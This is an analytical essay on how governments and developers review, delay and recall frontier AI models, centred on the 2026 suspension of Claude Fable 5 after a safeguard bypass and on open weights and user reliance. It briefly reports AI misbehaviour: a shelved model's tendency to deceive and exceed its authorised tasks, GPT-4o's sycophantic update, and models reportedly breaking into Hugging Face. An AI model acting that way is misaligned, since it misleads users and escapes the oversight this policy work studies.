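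Whether officials can check what developers tell them is a more immediate problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, describes the intended approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The report finds that California still has to make basic choices, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs stronger outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

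Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this. Although verification is an aim of the policy, SB 53 mandates no audit and relies mainly on the companies for regular information.

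### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority much earlier notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. Since training can take months, the Commission's AI Office may know about a model long before its launch, but the office doesn't automatically get a copy to test.

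The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice explains how a company can show that it has met these requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but must show this another way.

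Under the code, a developer completes a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It also has independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer submits a model report to the AI Office by launch, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

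Even this deadline can be extended. If the office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, and the developer sends an interim report, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days (three weeks) after launch. In the hypothetical example of a model that users quickly come to rely on, withdrawal stopped being worthwhile on day 10, before the full report would be due.

The developer doesn't need the office's approval to proceed. The Commission can use its powers mostly after release. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also call for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover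 of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Companies that put models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

Of the Western rules compared here, the EU's therefore provide the strongest legal response to a release that turns out badly. The EU still has to act before the release becomes hard to reverse. The early notice it receives is useful mainly if the AI Office uses the months before launch to prepare.

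Definitions also vary between jurisdictions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that small differences in definition and scope have been significant obstacles to legislation. A developer can be required to notify regulators in Brussels about a model at 10²⁵ operations, while the California and New York laws do not cover that model until it passes 10²⁶.

### China

Chinese regulators can block a generative AI service before it launches. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most general chatbots. The regulator's local office examines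 the application before the national office does, and the company is expected to have its filing accepted before it opens the service to the public.

The tests mainly cover what the service says. A technical standard issued in 2024 to support the filings lists 31 kinds of risk, many of them related to politics, discrimination, commercial misconduct or personal rights. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers sample 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also prepare questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.

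China's system is good evidence that a government can make developers wait without ending the release of competitive models. It is weaker evidence that waiting catches the dangers frontier evaluators worry about, since a model could pass a test of political content and still be very good at hacking. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so internal deployment needs no filing. Because the rules were written for services, they don't clearly cover a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

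### What developers require of themselves

Company policies often set stricter conditions than the law. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has adopted safety cases in addition to its staged safety reviews. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. The people who want to proceed have to make that argument, whereas in many ordinary reviews someone has to find a reason to stop.

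The safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has the strongest veto. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model's risk is below the company's thresholds. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public can't easily see how often it disagrees with management.

Anthropic's policy has become less restrictive about release. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without safeguards that matched the model's abilities. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy now relies more on published safety goals and on risk reports every three to six months, some of which outsiders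 review. Anthropic reportedly also favours compulsory testing and would let the government block dangerous deployments. These positions are consistent if the company believes that waiting is practical only when a rule binds every developer.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a joint safety commitment at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the announcement included no means of enforcement, and Duball's account does not tie the audits to a model's release.

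Pressure for speed can also weaken an internal review. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster testing of a model, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Staff had raised concerns months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If that account is accurate, none of the staff who saw the danger could make the company wait.

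The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 also concerned a company's own policy. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI released it without them. SB 53 obliges large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the group argued that the release broke the law.

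OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to act independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability. The company also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but it acknowledged that its framework was ambiguous and said it would clarify the wording.

The Midas Project's complaint is stronger if the framework's plain wording covers every model that is highly capable at hacking, and weaker if readers could reasonably understand it to cover only models with both capabilities. Either way, OpenAI wrote the condition, interpreted it and released the model before anyone outside the company could contest the interpretation. If a court eventually ruled against OpenAI, California law would cap the penalty at $1 million per violation.

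### Notice and hearings for the public

None of these rules gives the public a right to notice of a particular model before its release, or to a hearing. In California and New York, people may first learn of a model from a transparency report published at launch. New York will publish a list of registered developers, but not of their forthcoming models. The EU Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but doesn't require it to do so before a model is released. The code asks companies to publish summaries of their safety documents only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. China publishes a list of services whose filings it has accepted, after it has already decided to allow them.

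The federal review is the least open. De Mooy writes that officials reportedly told the government's testing centre to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, objects that this decision-making belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

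A public hearing on every model would be slow and could reveal weaknesses before the developer had fixed them. Public notice is easier, since a developer could announce a model a week before release and list the outside tests it had undergone without revealing how to misuse it. The state laws give the public a formal role only later, when anyone can report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident in the California and New York definitions apply only after harm has occurred.

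## Releases that governments and developers stopped or reversed

Few rules make a developer wait before releasing a model, but a release isn't always final. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two frontier models offline and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch. Both companies also held models back voluntarily. The Anthropic case comes closest so far to testing whether anyone can undo a quick release.

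### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, only to selected organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to everyone else with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

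Outsiders had tested these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had offered rewards for breaking them, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour). The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in what the company called a brief initial testing window. The US government also took part in the testing, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had told officials several times when it planned to launch, and they hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

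The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

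On Friday 12 June, officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked all users. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 pm, three days after its launch.

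### Two accounts of the same day

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company had. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company received its first call at 1 pm on Friday and had 90 minutes to take the models down because of an unspecified national security threat. An administration official said that talks had gone on for hours early that day. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a Politico report that the effort to get Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily lasted around 24 hours. Both sides could be right if officials raised the matter informally before they set a deadline.

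They also disagree about the danger. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's later comparison, in which several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could do the same.

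A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official making a similar point in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

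More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the office that Kessler named, tested both the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's researchers saw little wrong with the safeguards that had prompted the recall.

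Still, the comparison with weaker models comes from a company that wanted its product restored. A narrow bypass found within two days of launch could also be a fair reason to worry about what a hostile intelligence service might find with more time.

### The earlier dispute over Mythos

The recall came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people saw the recall as further punishment. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, denied that the recall was connected to the Pentagon dispute,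 according to Fortune (2026).

In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model with these hacking abilities, and chose not to release it to the public. It gave the model to 12 launch partners, and then to about 40 more companies, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. No law required this restriction, though Anthropic consulted US security agencies. The first model of this class available to the public was Fable 5, released about two months later.

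Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post account of what went wrong. The administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

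If the Post's account is right, this was a small fait accompli of the sliced kind that Schelling described, since the extra organisations were already on the list when officials heard about them. But it was easy to undo. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Officials didn't acquiesce, either. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the recall, over Mythos access for an entity that it linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that such suspicions were part of the motive. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched.

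Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy's warning, but officials had already spent weeks considering using this legal tool against the company, so the government responded faster than it might have otherwise. A developer on better terms with the White House might have had more time to fix the problem, or might never have received a letter.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department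 lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. If the comparison is sound, the new classifier can't have made the public much safer.

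Anthropic's promises may matter more. It said it would give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help the testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for joint research and work towards a shared voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have narrowed the dispute in June, though officials who distrusted Anthropic might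 also have distrusted its scores.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) examines the letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he didn't define a breach or offer notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### What the recall shows about reversal

A government can withdraw a hosted model in an evening. This is strong evidence against any claim that release alone makes a model impossible to recall. In this case, the reviewer acted only after the launch, but still before the release was locked in.

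But the case shows only that lock-in took longer than three days. Anthropic's "hundreds of millions" refers to how widely it had deployed the model, and far fewer people could have come to depend on it that quickly. Customers could also return to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Nobody knows whether officials would have sent the same letter after six months, when hospitals or banks might have built services around the model.

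Three days was enough to hurt some customers. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that some business systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been relying on Fable 5 without choosing it. Spencer Fane adds that many contracts did not provide for a suspension of this length, which was too long to treat as an ordinary outage and perhaps too short to let a customer terminate.

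Officials also acted quickly because they skipped much of a normal review. Kessler told the House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The order was close to a recall on suspicion and may have been a mistake.

Government testers, the UK institute and paid hackers had all worked on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but none of them is known to have reported the technique that Amazon's researchers found within two days of the release. A longer testing window might have exposed it, but so might more testers. The case fits fairly well with Gans's argument that people learn things from using a model that they miss in the laboratory, as long as someone can still withdraw the model when a problem is found.

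### An export law used as a recall power

No statute gave the government a process for recalling an unsafe AI model, so Lutnick used export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers his letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its goods will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

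Use of Fable 5 is hard to treat as an export because the model never left Anthropic's control. Users send questions over the internet and receive answers without seeing the model's parameters. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export-control bureau said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress has been considering a bill to extend the bureau's authority to remote access, which suggests that the bureau didn't already have it.

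Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government might reply that access to a model's answers could amount to access to the technology, because foreign laboratories can train their own models on a large number of answers from an American one. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like its source code. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

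A court might have agreed, but Legion LegalTech filed its suit on 23 June and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic hadn't waited for a court. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so defying the government would have been very damaging. A developer with less to lose might have kept its model running while it sued, which would have added the court's time to the response time.

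The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit. This is a good objection to controls that require sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do. It is less convincing when the control is shutting down a hosted model, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint and the order stopped the service within hours.

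The power would not suit many other problems. The letter restricted only foreign nationals' access, so a developer that could verify citizenship could have kept serving Americans. The letter was based on the danger from foreign military intelligence, a reason that would be hard to apply to a model that gave dangerous medical advice. The export rules also exempt widely distributed software, an exemption that might cover an open-weight model even if someone could retrieve the copies.

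On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had evaluated the model, whether his department had held comparable models to the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) shows how little outsiders knew about the process.

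### Launches that were delayed or dropped

Two White House offices next asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. A source said that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The Fable 5 intervention, by contrast, was a response to a flaw that someone had found in that model's safeguards.

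OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The public launch was set for the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

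The delay was about two-thirds as long as Fable 5's suspension and probably much less disruptive. Nobody had to move work off GPT-5.6, because hardly anyone had started using it. If officials had found a problem, they could have extended the preview without taking anything away from the public. However, the arrangement depended on OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing the government shut down Anthropic's models. The recall wasn't the only reason OpenAI cooperated, since it had already been working with officials on the release.

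In September OpenAI chose to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more prone to deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

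OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a launch date, even in a close race. Like the restriction on Mythos Preview, it also shows how easily a developer can respond before release, when it already has the test results and needs nobody's permission to wait. Neither case shows how a developer would treat an outsider's objection. OpenAI applied its own standard to its own tests, and if it had decided that the model was good enough, it could have launched without any American regulator's approval.

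### Is this licensing?

After the Fable 5 order, an unnamed person told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." Many commentators have since agreed, although Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the voluntary programme had become involuntary and that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico.

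Conner also wrote the fullest version of the argument, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that although no single step created a licensing system, together the steps amount to one because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries about secret and unlimited discretion. For instance, the White House could approve one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

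Kessler's testimony supports part of this. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway. A developer that has seen those tools used may reasonably treat a request as mandatory.

However, an administration official told Axios that only models at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government, which would exclude most releases. There is also a legal objection to calling this a licence. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully create a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt. So far, though, companies have complied before courts had much chance to rule.

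"Licensing" accurately describes the pressure on a few developers, but it suggests a more orderly process than there has been. An applicant for an ordinary licence can find out what it has to show, gets a decision with reasons, and can appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of this in June. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the Fable 5 order came before the government could have set up the testing process that Trump ordered ten days earlier. The framework finished in August may have made decisions more regular, but it is secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials cleared the powerful models that Anthropic has released since then, or what officials would have done if Anthropic hadn't asked.

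It would be a clearer test if a developer refused a request to wait and launched a Mythos-class model anyway. If the government then did nothing, the system would look voluntary.

On the night of the recall, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that officials had used the power without such a process. In effect, the government had presented Anthropic's customers with a fait accompli, since they had no notice and could only accept the loss or sue.

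### How long responses take

Other authorities have moved more slowly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a consumer-protection investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. In late October, the FTC was still demanding testimony from executives.

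In late December 2025, users began making large numbers of sexualised images of real people with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. X announced limits on the feature under pressure from several governments. The European Commission then opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 under the EU's law on online platforms. Among other things, the Commission examined whether X had assessed the risks before it added Grok's functions, as the law requires, so it was checking this duty only after the functions had been deployed.

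| Case | Who acted | How soon | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Before public release | A version with safeguards reached the public about two months later |
| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | 3 days after launch; about 1 day after Amazon's warning | Offline within 5 hours of the order; back after 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | White House, with OpenAI's consent | Before public release | Public launch 13 days after the preview began |
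| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Before public release | No October launch; a later model came out in November |
| Grok's image tools | European Commission | About a month to open a formal investigation | X had announced limits before the investigation opened |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission | Months; still gathering evidence in late October | Demands for documents and testimony |

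The FTC and European Commission cases are slow partly because the agencies have to establish that a company broke the law, and the company can answer the accusation. Lutnick only had to assert a risk. A regulator that had to give reasons and hear the developer would probably have taken longer than a day to decide on Fable 5, but it might have concluded that no recall was needed.

The table includes cases because somebody acted, so it can't show how often nobody did, and four out of six is not the rate at which dangerous releases are stopped. Four interventions would be a perfect record if only four releases should have been stopped, but a 10% success rate if 40 should have been, and the other 36 might never have made the news. Nobody knows which number is closer. Some of the interventions may not belong in the count, because if Anthropic is right about Amazon's finding, the Fable 5 recall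 stopped a release that wasn't especially dangerous.

The cases also aren't independent. Three of the six involve the hacking abilities of models at about the level of Mythos, and the same administration dealt with both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within a month. Someone estimating a rate would have to list releases, decide which had serious problems without knowing how reviewers responded, and then count the responses. Perez's study of AI incidents comes closer because it starts from harms rather than interventions.

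## What makes a release hard to undo

Recalling Claude Fable 5 would have been harder if outsiders had held copies of the model or if customers had used it for a year. A developer can also become committed before release, such as by promising a launch date or using the model internally.

### Copies

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and through an interface that other companies' software can use. The company promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights (the model's parameters) by 4 November, and it published them that day on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Until then Moonshot could have withdrawn the model much as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, but now anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them.

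Kimi K3.1 Pro performs nearly as well as the best closed models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). No earlier open-weight model had come this close to the frontier.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before publication by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over K3, and someone with the weights and enough computing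 power could try to train the missing skills back in.

A regulator who found a serious problem today would still have some options, partly because the model is so big. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the files would be 2.8 terabytes, and very few people own a computer that could run them. Most users will rely on a hosting company, and a regulator can order companies in its own country to stop hosting the model. These hosts aren't hard to find. When K3 came out in July, Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. K3's licence also requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot should know who the largest hosts are.

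A regulator could also ask Hugging Face to take the files down, forbid banks from using the model, or warn software companies to fix their flaws faster. These steps would reduce casual misuse, but they wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group that had its own copy and machines. Those are the users a regulator would worry about most. American export controls on chips wouldn't help much either, since Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own systems.

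Recalling one open-weight model may also achieve little when a similar one is available. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, slightly better than K3.1 Pro, so attackers who lost K3.1 Pro could switch to it. This is a fair argument against a recall, but it also means that each open release weakens the case for stopping the next one, much like Schelling's salami tactics.

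Outsiders could test the model for 12 days after the hosted launch while Moonshot could still hold the weights back, but that wasn't long enough for a full test. A 28-day test that began on 23 October would have ended on 20 November, 16 days after Moonshot published the weights.

### Reliance on a familiar model

OpenAI had complete control over GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but its first attempt to withdraw the model failed. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*).

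Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. People who complained of being forced to switch were more likely to frame the matter as one of users' rights. This suggests part of the anger was about how OpenAI withdrew the model, which the company could have changed by giving users notice or a choice. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how many users felt this way.

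In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) concludes that emotional attachment shortens the period in which anyone can change a model for safety reasons. He examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. This is good evidence that some people were attached to GPT-4o, but it can't show how quickly attachment grows, because all the posts date from the same two days.

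OpenAI was also replacing an old model with a new one, not removing a dangerous product, so it had little reason to put up with a protest. In the reversal inequality, the expected harm that withdrawal would avoid was small, and a modest downside was enough to outweigh it. The same users might have protested just as loudly about a safety recall, but OpenAI would have had a better reason to hold firm.

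Four months earlier, the company had reversed a change to the same model with much less trouble. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

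OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it in small trials, although some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Popularity alone didn't make the update hard to undo. Users had had only a few days to get used to it, and OpenAI could restore the version they had used the week before. In the August episode, users had had about 15 months with GPT-4o. Two episodes can't show how fast reliance grows, but they fit the idea that reversal gets harder with time.

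Reliance can also fade. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 190 days after the company first tried to withdraw it. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, and OpenAI had given its newer models more of the warmth that people missed. Protests continued, and Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, but this time the withdrawal lasted.

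The wait may have been harmful. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) records eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. These allegations don't establish how much of the harm, if any, came after August 2025. If some of it did, the restoration harmed some of OpenAI's customers in a way that the protesters couldn't have foreseen.

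### How hard it is for businesses to switch

AI developers often retire old models, and researchers can study these retirements to learn how a recall would affect businesses. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved an application off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The table gives the median size of the change for each type of application.

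| Type of application | Share of applications | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the model written instructions only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Has the model search a collection of documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a version of the model with extra training of its own | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Switching models is a small job for most of these applications, yet Kim estimates that 82% of the changes came after the old model had shut down, with a median delay of 39 days. Longer notice greatly reduced the share of late changes, from 89% after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days to 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. A safety recall gives no notice, so many applications would probably stop working. Some would fail without anyone realizing, like a program for identifying dog breeds that kept returning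 "Golden Retriever" after its model had shut down.

The 82% overstates the damage. Kim's coders found that only 40% of the late changes repaired something that had broken, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage. The study also covers public code, much of which may matter only to its author. A hospital would have to test a replacement before trusting it, even if the code change was six lines long.

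*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding case at Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system's model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be retired. The team compared possible replacements for accuracy, style, speed, price and availability in six regions, and chose two that together matched or improved on the old model at a lower price. Verint has had to replace its model about once a year. Practice seems to make migration faster. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that another company, Tursio, needed a couple of months for its first migration and later cut this to a couple of weeks.

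A developer that replaces its models every few months forces customers to learn how to switch, which should make any single model easier to recall. Kim's data only partly support this idea. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of changes that were late was 73% both the first time and afterwards, but the median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22.

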